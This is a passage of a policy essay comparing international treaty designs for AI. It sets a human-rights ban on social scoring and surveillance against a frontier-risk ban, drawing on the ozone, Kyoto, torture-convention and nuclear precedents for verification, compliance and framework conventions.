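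*A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that eastern China was also releasing more of two chemicals that factories use or produce when they make CFC-11, which suggests that companies were making the gas there as well as using it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam.

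China increased its factory inspections, and global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 level. There was apparently no formal finding that China had broken the protocol. The informal response seems to have worked, but only after years of illegal production. Scientists estimate that an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 had built up in foam and equipment by 2020, and much of it will leak out.

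The ozone treaty's fund has since set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring. Air samples alone cannot always show whether CFCs were made illegally, because the protocol still allows companies to make them as feedstock, an ingredient used up in making something else. Investigators therefore have to distinguish leaks of permitted gas from illegal production. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* tries to do this with a statistical model of the whole production chain.

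For AI, the main difference is that training a prohibited model releases nothing a foreign laboratory could sample. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but these reveal little about what its computers are doing.

### Kyoto's reviewers and judges

The Kyoto Protocol had outside experts check governments' emissions figures. Each industrialised country compiled a yearly inventory of its emissions, mostly by multiplying the amount of an activity by its emission rate. For example, it multiplied the tonnes of coal burned by the carbon dioxide released per tonne. A team of experts from several countries then reviewed the inventory and sometimes visited the country. If a government did not correct a faulty figure, the team could calculate a cautious estimate to replace it. The team could also refer a problem to the Compliance Committee, but it could not declare a breach.

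That committee had two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice and early warnings. The enforcement branch decided whether industrialised countries had met their emission limits and followed the reporting rules. If a country exceeded its limit, it had to submit a plan for complying, could no longer sell emission allowances, and lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

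Greece was the first country the enforcement branch found in breach. Reviewers who visited in 2007 learned that Greece was moving its inventory work to a new institution and could not show that it would keep the necessary expertise. In April 2008 the branch found that Greece had broken the rules on inventory systems and barred it from emissions trading. Greece reorganised the work and regained its trading rights that November.

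This was quick, and the penalty suited the breach, since other countries should not have to buy allowances based on unreliable figures. But Greece wanted to comply and had broken an administrative rule. Canada left the protocol before the branch could rule on its case. The penalties' legal basis was also uncertain, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted the compliance system in 2005 by an ordinary decision. A frontier-risk protocol could avoid this problem by including the penalties in its original text.

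### Prison visits under the torture convention

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture may be the best precedent for the AI design. All parties to the 1984 convention must report on what they do to prevent torture. The 2002 protocol adds a system of visits for the states that accept it. More than ninety of the convention's more than 170 parties have done so.

A state that joins the protocol agrees in advance to let an international subcommittee of 25 independent experts visit any place where it detains people and speak to the detainees in private. The state can object to a particular visit only for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder at the prison, and only temporarily. It must also set up a national body that makes its own visits. The protocol allows no reservations.

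The subcommittee exists to prevent abuse, so it advises governments rather than putting them on trial. It sends its report to the government confidentially and publishes it if the government asks. If a government refuses to cooperate, the convention's main committee can publish the report or make a public statement, but it cannot impose a penalty.

Australia joined the protocol in 2017. In October 2022 the subcommittee suspended a visit there because New South Wales would not let its experts into any detention site and Queensland restricted their access. It cancelled the rest of the visit the following February. The federal government had accepted the visits, but the states ran most of the prisons. An AI protocol could face the same problem wherever local police or private companies control the systems that inspectors want to see.

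### A system for each AI protocol

The AI protocols could divide the four steps like this:

| Step | Rights protocol | Frontier-risk protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | State reports, laws, purchase records, complaints and visits | Declarations of large computing sites, chip records, inspections and tests of AI models |
| Reviewing it | Independent human-rights experts with technical advisers | A technical commission |
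| Finding a breach | The same experts, in published decisions | A council of governments, on the commission's advice and within a few weeks |
| Responding | Recommendations, help with replacing banned systems, and remedies in national courts | An order to switch off the computers, then sanctions |

### Checking for social scoring and surveillance

State reports alone would add little to a ban meant to protect human rights. The Council of Europe's AI convention already has a mechanism for reviewing compliance, as Hoxtell notes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). Governments also usually write more about their laws than about what their police do.

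Purchase records are harder to present favorably. A city that wants to track faces across thousands of cameras normally has to buy cameras, software and storage. The protocol could require public authorities to list every purchase of an AI system for identifying, tracking or rating people, in a register that the expert committee can search. Security services would ask for exemptions, and an official could describe a face-tracking system as traffic management, so the register would work best as a source of leads.

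Complaints would expose only some violations. A tenant who loses a housing benefit because of a low social score will probably find out why, but a protester whom the police track by camera may never know. The protocol could therefore accept complaints from journalists and campaign groups who have evidence of a system but cannot name a victim.

Visits would need more technical skill than prison visits do. An expert visiting a prison can count the beds and talk to the prisoners, but the same expert in a police control room would see officers looking at screens. To learn whether the officers were carrying out mass surveillance, the committee's advisers would have to read the system's logs and find out how many people it had tracked, who had authorised the tracking and how long the system kept the results. Officials could alter the logs before the visit, so the advisers should also be able to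 question the supplier.

Montreal's patient approach would suit this protocol fairly well. If a government admits that several of its cities have bought banned systems, a plan with deadlines and some money for replacements will probably achieve more than sanctions. This approach would do little about a government that surveils its opponents on purpose, though a published decision might still help lawyers and opposition politicians there.

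### Checking computing sites and chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the verification of large-scale AI into two jobs. Inspectors must check that declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are, and that there are no large undeclared ones. They can draw on six largely independent kinds of evidence:

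- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the first three until much more research is done.

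Two papers from 2026 suggest that this research is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* contains a schematic design for a device that would capture a computing cluster's network traffic so that states could later check it in a way they all trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip. Neither is close to a tested system for a site that has tens of thousands of chips and an owner who may be trying to cheat.

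Physical inspections can be deployed now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Most of these ideas are a few years old. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) identified ten verification methods, and Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

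The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) takes that argument to its conclusion. Its parties would accept continuous checks at declared computing sites. If the available methods could not rule out prohibited work on some chips, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would make sure they stayed off. This would be reliable but very expensive, because owners would lose the use of costly chips. The expense might persuade them to pay for better sensors.

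A developer could give inspectors a weaker model to test than the one it uses, so inspectors would need evidence that they were testing the model in use. The tests also have to measure the right thing. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can prove that a model scored below some limit without proving that the model is safe.

### Finding hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked which parts would fail first as dangerous systems came to need less computing power. They expect that inspectors could control chips at known sites, by shutting the sites down if necessary. They also think governments could track new chips, because one company makes the essential lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and one manufactures nearly all the most advanced chips. The weak point is chips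 already sold. The paper considers only technical feasibility, so political resistance could cause the other parts to fail earlier.

The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It also used public sources to identify data centres that house 15% of the total, though it looked only for very large ones. Intelligence agencies could surely find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

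Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A rough calculation shows what a smaller site could do. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the time needed for a training run is the total number of calculations divided by 4 × 10¹⁴ times the number of chips:

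| Training limit, in calculations | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 10 months | About a month |
| 10²⁶ | About 8 years | About 10 months |
| 10²⁷ | About 80 years | About 8 years |

If a protocol banned training above 10²⁷ calculations, a cheat would need a site so large that satellites would probably find it. If the ban started at 10²⁵, a cheat could break it within weeks at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. The drafters should therefore choose the limit and the detection methods together. If the parties later lower the limit, they may no longer be able to verify it with satellites and would have to rely more on informants and intelligence.

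### Deciding quickly

The Montreal procedure would be too slow for a frontier-risk protocol. A government accused of a breach has three months to reply, and six months can pass before the Implementation Committee receives the file. Finke estimated that building a frontier data centre takes only four months.

A government may also turn inspectors away. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, and the United States did not formally report it as non-compliant until January 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make a refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. The AI council could then act on the refusal without having to prove what the inspectors would have found.

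Final decisions should probably stay with the council rather than the inspectors, because sanctions over frontier AI could start a serious conflict. But inspectors could have the power to order a short pause, perhaps of two weeks, while the council considers the evidence. A false alarm would delay a company's training by two weeks, which is expensive but tolerable if it happens rarely.

### One data centre under both protocols

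Suppose a company in Arvania, the imaginary state that has ratified both protocols, runs a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. It uses 19,000 to train a frontier model and has declared this. It rents the other 1,000 to the interior ministry, whose software tracks people by their faces across 100,000 street cameras. The frontier-risk protocol permits the training, and the rights protocol bans the surveillance.

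The frontier inspectors cannot ignore the ministry's chips, since 1,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ calculations in about ten months. They need to establish that the chips are running a finished model, not training a new one. In doing so, they may learn that the chips receive a constant stream of video and that the customer is the interior ministry, but they would not learn whether the ministry was tracking protesters or counting cars.

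The rights inspectors would start at the ministry. They would read the contract and the law that supposedly authorises the system, examine the search logs and interview police officers. They might visit the data centre to check that the ministry had deleted its old recordings, but they would have no reason to look at the frontier model.

| Evidence | Frontier inspectors | Rights inspectors |
|---|---|---|
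| Number of chips and their power use | Yes | No |
| Whether the ministry's chips are training a model | Yes | No |
| Safety tests on the frontier model | Yes | No |
| The ministry's contract | Only the customer's name and the number of chips | Yes |
| Searches for particular people | No | Yes, with names hidden where possible |
| Interviews | Engineers and data-centre staff | Police officers and people under surveillance |

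The rights committee could find Arvania in breach while the training continued lawfully. If the ministry then gave up its 1,000 chips, the company might add them to the training run, and it would have to amend its declaration under the frontier-risk protocol.

The result would be different if the same data centre were in one of the other imaginary states:

- Belmora has joined only the rights protocol. Visitors could examine the ministry's system, but nobody could inspect the 19,000 chips next to it. Other governments would probably know that the site existed, because it uses about 20 megawatts, but not what the company was training there.
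- Cordia has joined only the frontier-risk protocol. Inspectors could check all 20,000 chips. Once they had confirmed that the ministry's chips were not training a model, they would have nothing more to say about them, even if they were fairly sure what the system was for. Cordia might still be violating older human-rights treaties, but the inspectors would have no mandate to investigate that.
- Dunland has joined neither protocol. It would only have to report any serious incident at the site under the convention.

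### What the inspectors could share

In Arvania, having the two teams work together could have advantages. A joint secretariat could arrange their travel, train them in computer security and keep one list of large data centres. The frontier team could tell the rights team about the interior ministry's contract, which the ministry may have left out of its own reports. One joint visit would also disturb the company less than two.

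But governments have reason to fear that inspectors will use their access for something else. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Companies worry about this too. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information.

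If frontier inspectors passed evidence to the rights committee, governments with mass-surveillance systems would have a strong reason to keep the inspectors out. Limiting this sharing to states that had joined both protocols could still do harm. If Cordia were considering the rights protocol, joining would make every frontier inspector in the country a possible witness against its police. Cordia might therefore not join, and its residents would go without the protocol's protection.

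The rights committee would lose rather little if the frontier inspectors did not share their findings with it. The inspectors could report that a ministry was analysing video, but not whom the ministry was watching or why. The committee would usually learn more from complaints, purchase records and its own visits. But if the inspectors did share their findings, the frontier-risk protocol could lose access to one of the few countries that matter to it. The two protocols should therefore probably share support staff, training and a list of sites, but have separate inspectors and files.

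This arrangement has a moral drawback, because a frontier inspector in Cordia might see clear signs that a system was helping the police hunt down dissidents and would have to say nothing. Experts working under the torture convention's protocol also keep their findings confidential so that they can go on visiting prisons. But they can at least raise what they have seen with the government, which a frontier inspector would have no authority to do.

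The protocol could limit what inspectors see. Under the START I nuclear treaty, inspectors who permanently monitored certain sites checked vehicles and containers large enough to hold a weapon covered by the treaty. Similarly, inspectors at a data centre could record the number of chips, the amount of computing and whether a model was in training, without examining the content. The 2025 draft superintelligence treaty also provides for different methods at different sites, depending partly on each site's sensitivity for national security.

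Monitoring devices would need particularly strict limits. A device that captured all the traffic at the Arvanian data centre could collect the video of everyone the ministry was watching, creating a second surveillance archive. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they recommend technology that lets inspectors get an answer without seeing the data behind it. Until such technology works, the protocol should require recordings to be kept in sealed storage at the site, examined by inspectors only in the presence of the host state, and destroyed by a set date.

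## One framework or separate treaties

If the two AI protocols need their own inspectors, files, voting rules and entry-into-force thresholds, their supporters might reasonably ask why they should share a convention at all. The case for sharing one has four premises:

1. Both kinds of prohibition need international agreement.
2. Separate treaties would split states into rival blocs or produce conflicting rules.
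3. A framework convention would reduce that risk at an acceptable cost.
4. Separate protocols would stop a dispute over one subject from blocking the other.

If all four are true, states should put both prohibitions under one framework. Villalobos and Maas defend the second and third at length, but they compare a framework with separate AI treaties in general. They do not discuss pairing a rights ban with a frontier-risk ban.

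### Does each ban need a treaty?

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and gives three reasons for preferring international agreements to national laws. Governments probably cannot verify compliance alone, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. Harm from AI crosses borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

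These reasons fit a ban on dangerous frontier systems much better than a ban on social scoring, which the European Union has already banned in its own AI law without waiting for other countries. An opponent could therefore accept the premise for one kind of ban and reject it for the other. Supporters of a rights treaty can answer that it would be harder for later governments to abandon than a national law, and that it would help regulators obtain evidence from foreign suppliers. These benefits make a treaty useful for the rights ban, but it is indispensable only for the frontier ban.

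Some researchers doubt that states can agree on either kind of treaty soon. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to strengthen the existing "regime complex" instead. This is the loose collection of UN bodies, clubs such as the G7 and BRICS, standards organisations, safety institutes and summits that already deal with AI. These bodies would rely on soft law, such as voluntary codes and declarations, which might lead to treaties later. In another proposal, an international organisation would certify that states meet common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

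Voluntary codes are easier to agree on, but they are poorly suited to prohibitions. A government that stops its companies from building a valuable system will want more from its rivals than a declaration they can drop after an election. The certification scheme is stronger because it uses trade, though it would work only if the largest markets took part.

### Rival blocs and conflicting rules

Villalobos and Maas think states may write two competing AI treaties if current trends continue. The United States and allies such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom might conclude one on the safety of AI models, with duties light enough to preserve their lead. Countries in the Global South that felt excluded might conclude another under Chinese leadership, with stricter limits on risk and strong duties to share AI's benefits. Villalobos and Maas see early signs of this in two General Assembly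 resolutions from 2024. The American-led resolution concentrated on safe and trustworthy AI, while the Chinese-led one concentrated on helping other countries build AI capacity.

Those resolutions are weak evidence of a split, since the Assembly adopted both without a vote. The talks on military AI are a better example. According to *AI in the Military Domain*, a July 2026 article in the online law journal Just Security, the Netherlands started a series of summits in 2023 and did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia has since called the summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others.

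But both examples concern rival efforts on the same subject. A rights treaty and a frontier-risk treaty would cover different subjects, and a state could join both, just as most states have joined the separate treaties on torture and chemical weapons. The danger that Villalobos and Maas describe would arise if the United States and China each sponsored a frontier-risk treaty. Adding a rights protocol to one of those treaties would not reunite the two sides, and might divide them further if one side disliked the protocol.

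There is better evidence for the worry that separate treaties will set conflicting rules. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid factories in developing countries to replace CFCs with HFCs, while the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the gases that industrialised countries had to limit. States did not resolve this conflict until the Kigali Amendment, nineteen years after the Kyoto Protocol.

Two AI treaties could conflict in a similar way. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that cloud companies identify their customers, and one scheme they describe would have the companies report on a customer's staff and intended uses. A treaty against mass surveillance might restrict that kind of record-keeping. If both sets of negotiators shared a secretariat, someone would be more likely to notice the problem early. But the HFC case shows that states can repair a conflict without merging the treaties. Drafters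 could also reduce the risk by stating in each AI treaty which rule prevails.

Separate treaties also take up diplomats' time. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and reports that states of all sizes struggle to take part properly. A framework would save only some of this time, because the parties to each protocol would still need their own meetings. A common secretariat could hold these meetings in the same city in the same fortnight, which would help small delegations.

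### What a framework would gain

Villalobos and Maas think that vague shared duties could bring rival groups of states into one treaty. The convention might cover risks from advanced AI, the misuse of deepfakes and the sharing of benefits in general terms, and leave the details to protocols. They cite the weapons convention, concluded during the Cold War, as a framework that bridged a political divide. They add that a framework makes it harder for governments to pick different negotiating partners for each issue, so states outside the leading group can expect a seat in later talks.

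Supporters' other main argument is that a framework keeps options open. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma behind this argument. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, people and companies depend on it too much to change it easily. A detailed treaty written now might set the wrong rules, and multilateral treaties are very hard to amend. A framework would let states set up the institutions first and write the rules once they know more. Lawyers made a similar case for a framework convention on nanotechnology in the 2000s, but states never negotiated one, so that example cannot show whether the method works for a new technology.

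This is a good argument for leaving some matters open, such as which tests to use or where to set a threshold, but a poor one for postponing either ban. Governments already know what social scoring is and can decide whether to allow it. A temporary ban on dangerous frontier systems can itself keep options open, because states can lift a ban but cannot undo a catastrophe. Villalobos and Maas accept part of this point. They write that AI's global risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or harder to repair, and they question whether the world can safely start with broad, unspecific duties.

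### Deadlock

Matz-Lück raised a more basic doubt about the method. According to Villalobos and Maas, she argues that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate. Governments that could agree on specific duties would write them into the first treaty. Those that cannot should expect long and difficult talks over any protocol with specific and enforceable duties.

If she is right, frameworks may not be to blame for slow protocols. States choose frameworks for subjects on which they disagree, and that disagreement would probably have slowed a separate treaty too. The years between the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol therefore do not show that the convention caused the delay.

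Stalemates can end, as the ozone talks showed. But new scientific findings and the prospect of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals helped those negotiators, and a framework convention on AI could not produce either kind of help by itself.

The deadlock argument applies differently to the two AI bans. Governments have already rejected social scoring and mass surveillance on paper, so the main obstacle to a rights protocol is that some governments do not want to be bound. The hardest disagreement over frontier systems is between the few countries that can build them. General duties shared with 190 other states seem unlikely to bring the United States and China closer to agreement on inspections.

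### Empty institutions

A framework that never leads to strict protocols may do harm as well as waste time. Villalobos and Maas borrow the term "empty institutions" from Radoslav Dimitrov, a scholar of international relations at Western University in Canada. According to a clip at the start of the Ecopolitics Podcast's interview with him, governments can answer demands for action by saying they have already set up such an institution and need nothing else. This relieves the political pressure for a real policy and makes inaction look legitimate.

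Villalobos and Maas reply that almost any agreement may be better than none, because regular conferences and networks of national officials can slowly fill its gaps. This does not fully address Dimitrov's concern that a weak treaty makes a strong one less likely, because it only compares a weak treaty with no treaty.

The weapons convention's weak rules on land mines did not stop some governments from leaving the talks and writing a full ban. But Just Security reports that many major military powers want to keep the discussion of autonomous weapons inside the convention because they can block any outcome there. Although the convention has five protocols in force, opponents of new rules can still benefit from keeping a subject there.

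Governments would probably find it easiest to use an AI convention as an excuse for delaying a ban in its first few years, when it would have parties and annual meetings but no protocol in force. During that time, a government could answer every call for a ban by pointing to the talks.

### A minimum that becomes a maximum

General duties in framework conventions usually set a minimum and no upper limit, so governments can do much more if they wish. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for instance, lists taxes and limits on duty-free sales among the measures governments may use to reduce demand, and leaves them free to use others.

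Villalobos and Maas warn that less ambitious governments may treat the minimum as all that anyone can ask of them. They cite a 2021 review of climate policy by Isak Stoddard and colleagues, which suggests that cuts in emissions were slow at least partly because the climate convention lacked concrete duties. That is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody knows what governments would have done without the convention.

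An AI convention might require its parties to "take measures" against catastrophic risks. A government that runs a voluntary testing scheme could say that it complies, even if developers ignore the results. Drafters could add a sentence confirming that the convention allows stricter rules, but this would not make a reluctant government do more.

Villalobos and Maas answer all these objections mainly with their hybrid design, which sets precise duties wherever states already agree. The design helps on those subjects but can do little for a contested ban, where vague duties do the most harm.

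### One subject blocking another

The best support for the fourth premise is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons seven months before they could agree on new rules for mines. The objection is that legally separate protocols can still depend on the same meetings. Russia has shown this by blocking the convention's agenda and rules of procedure.

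Something similar happened at the United Nations in New York in 2026. Many governments wanted the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every member state, to work on recommendations about emerging technologies. According to Just Security, the United States opposed that one agenda item, so the commission met only informally, to discuss its working methods.

Majority voting would prevent most such obstruction, but it might also make the leading powers less willing to join. Just Security suggests that the sponsors of a new UN process on military AI could make the United States and Russia more willing to take part by requiring consensus for any outcome, since each could then block anything it found unacceptable. If the same is true of an AI convention, the third and fourth premises conflict. A framework can bridge rival blocs only if the leading powers join, but consensus, the rule most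 likely to attract them, would let them use one protocol to hold up the other.

Nobody has tested whether the leading countries would accept a veto limited to the frontier-risk protocol. A government that sees UN decisions on AI as a threat to its sovereignty might well refuse.

### A conditional treaty on AI safety

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, recommend a treaty on frontier safety alone. They call it conditional because developers could keep training powerful systems as long as they passed a set of checks:

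- The treaty would set a threshold of computing power above which the checks apply.
- Government AI safety institutes would test models during training, with at least partial access to their inner workings.
- Accredited private firms could examine each developer's security and risk management.
- If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to stop the training.

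The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian systems. Its parties would have to include the United States and China. Unlike the CIGI protocol, it would make no exception for a joint international laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes set the threshold. The proposals they reviewed put it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range, so negotiators would have a lot to settle. A more serious difficulty is that the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Institutes that insisted on certainty would have to stop nearly everything above the threshold, but if they accepted less, the treaty would allow systems whose risks nobody understood well.

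The paper describes the advantages that Villalobos and Maas claim for a framework, then recommends a treaty limited to the risks the paper covers, without arguing that a framework would be worse. It sets aside problems such as inequality and damage to the labour market because the proposals it reviews do not directly apply to them. It also concedes that governments may not act until AI has caused some visible harm, and therefore calls for companies to report incidents now, which is one of the few duties that a rights protocol could share.

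### A ban on superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. The draft would ban all training above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site.

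An International Superintelligence Agency would run the system. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the agency's fifteen-member council, but no veto. In an emergency, the agency's head could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would last at most thirty days unless the council approved it. As a last resort, parties could sabotage or attack AI facilities, even in countries that had never joined.

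Few governments that wanted only a ban on social scoring would want to join a convention that might draw them into such a dispute. The draft is therefore an extreme case in which separate treaties would clearly suit both sides better. Its annotations describe it as an illustration by people who are not experts in international law.

According to the annotations, several treaties would probably cover the draft's contents in practice, as happened with nuclear weapons. States adopted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991. The states that wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign inspections to an agency that had existed for more than a decade. No such agency exists for AI, so the draft creates one.

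The nuclear case is good evidence that separate treaties can share an institution without belonging to a common convention. It is weaker evidence about combining safety with human rights, because all of these agreements deal with nuclear energy or weapons. A free-standing AI treaty also would not save its negotiators much work on institutions, because the draft has most of the institutional features of a framework convention, including a conference of the parties, a secretariat and annexes that the parties can revise.

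### Bringing the military talks together

Governments already face a similar choice over military AI, where they could continue with scattered discussions or bring them into a single UN process. Just Security's list of existing efforts includes the expert group on autonomous weapons, the summits that the Netherlands began, and a political declaration that the United States has stopped promoting. States also held informal talks in Geneva in June 2026 under a General Assembly resolution.

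Most states in Geneva wanted a single process. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, with a mandate to work on specific topics such as measures to build confidence between armed forces. Just Security calls this the most realistic way forward, though such a group would produce recommendations, not a treaty.

The leading powers disagreed about it. China supported a new process. Russia attended but insisted on consensus and on the presence of all the big powers. The United States stayed away, having argued that it would be a gross violation of national sovereignty for the UN to determine the future of AI.

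Even supporters of the single process are keeping the summits. During the June meetings, Kenya announced that it would host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027. A new working group would therefore add a forum before it replaced any, and an AI framework convention would probably do the same. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, would remain in force.

Just Security argues that a process is universal if every state can take part, even if some do not. That definition could work for a rights protocol, but it is far too weak for a frontier-risk protocol, which would not control American laboratories if the United States declined to join.

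### What the two sides fear

Some supporters of frontier bans fear any arrangement that starts slowly. The notes to the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It advise against smaller first steps that would keep open the option of halting AI research later, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. A convention that postponed its bans to later protocols would face the same objection. The notes do not mention rights protocols, so the objection is to delay rather than to sharing a treaty with human-rights campaigners.

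Neither Villalobos and Maas nor Scholefield and colleagues report any objection by rights advocates to having their concerns covered in the same treaty as frontier safety. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) discusses a framework convention on another human-rights subject, the effects of business on human rights and sustainability.

Rights advocates would still have reason to scrutinize some frontier proposals. The superintelligence draft would ban the teaching and publication of certain AI research, and its inspectors could monitor the whereabouts of people who used to work on it. A group campaigning against mass surveillance might not want its protocol to appear beside such rules, or it might want a shared convention so that it could limit them.

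### Three routes

States could start with the framework convention and add both bans as protocols. They could instead conclude the more urgent ban as a free-standing treaty, with a clause that lets its parties attach it to a convention later. Or they could keep the two treaties permanently separate and have one scientific body advise both.

| | Framework first | One ban first, framework later | Separate treaties, shared scientific body |
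|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | An early start, but the bans wait for later talks | Probably fastest for the chosen ban | Each ban moves at its own pace |
| Membership | Broad for the convention, uncertain for the protocols | Perhaps narrow at first | Different for each treaty |
| Depth of duty | Shallow until a protocol enters into force | Deep from the start, on one subject | As deep as each group of parties will accept |
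| Coherence | Common definitions and procedures | A later convention has to fit around the first ban | Common facts, but separate rules |

Neither form of treaty has always been faster to negotiate. Governments wrote and signed the mine ban within fourteen months of Canada's invitation, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START on and off for nine years, even though they were the only two parties. The climate protocol took longer to follow its framework than the ozone protocol did. The speed of agreement seems to depend more on what states have to give up than on the type of treaty.

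A separate treaty can be both strict and widely accepted. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to be implemented more robustly than frameworks. *If Anyone Builds It* counts 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and 191 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, against 128 for the weapons convention with its optional protocols. The comparison is somewhat biased toward separate treaties, because most armies had little use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, while the leading powers want frontier AI very much.

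The second route has partial precedents. Between 1989 and 2001, states wrote separate conventions on hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals and long-lasting pollutants. Since 2011 the three have shared an executive secretary, and their parties now hold their conferences together. This shows that states can coordinate treaties after writing them separately, but the conventions remain legally separate, so it doesn't show that states would turn one into a protocol.

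Much of the scientific advice for the third route already exists. The UN has a scientific panel, and the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which has contributions from 33 countries, focuses on advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate and biodiversity, and who recommend several complementary reports because states differ in their priorities. Common reports would help negotiators agree on facts, but two treaties could still impose contradictory requirements on companies.

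Many of the judgements behind this comparison depend on treaties about other things:

| Judgement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Governments keep old forums when they open new ones | Evidence from the talks on military AI |
| The United States would resist a UN process on AI | Evidence from its votes and absences, which a later government could change |
| Separate AI treaties would harden into American and Chinese blocs | A forecast, with some support from disputes over military AI |
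| Separate treaties can use one inspection agency | Evidence from nuclear treaties, applied to AI by analogy |
| A weak AI convention would reduce the pressure for bans | An analogy with environmental politics |
| A framework would lead to strict AI limits within a few years | An analogy with the ozone treaties, with the climate treaties pointing the other way |

On this evidence, the second route looks best for the frontier-risk ban. The few countries that can build the most dangerous systems could start talks without first settling the aims of a convention for everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues note that some proposals describe a two-state treaty as more feasible in the short term, and one of them gives priority to the United States and China. Other governments would have reason to resent terms they had no part in writing, as they have with the Council of Europe's conventions, so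 the first treaty should promise them a role in later decisions.

The rights ban does not depend on those talks. States that want it could proceed through the Council of Europe or a separate UN negotiation, and decide later whether a common convention would add anything. To keep that option open, both treaties should use compatible definitions of an AI system from the beginning.
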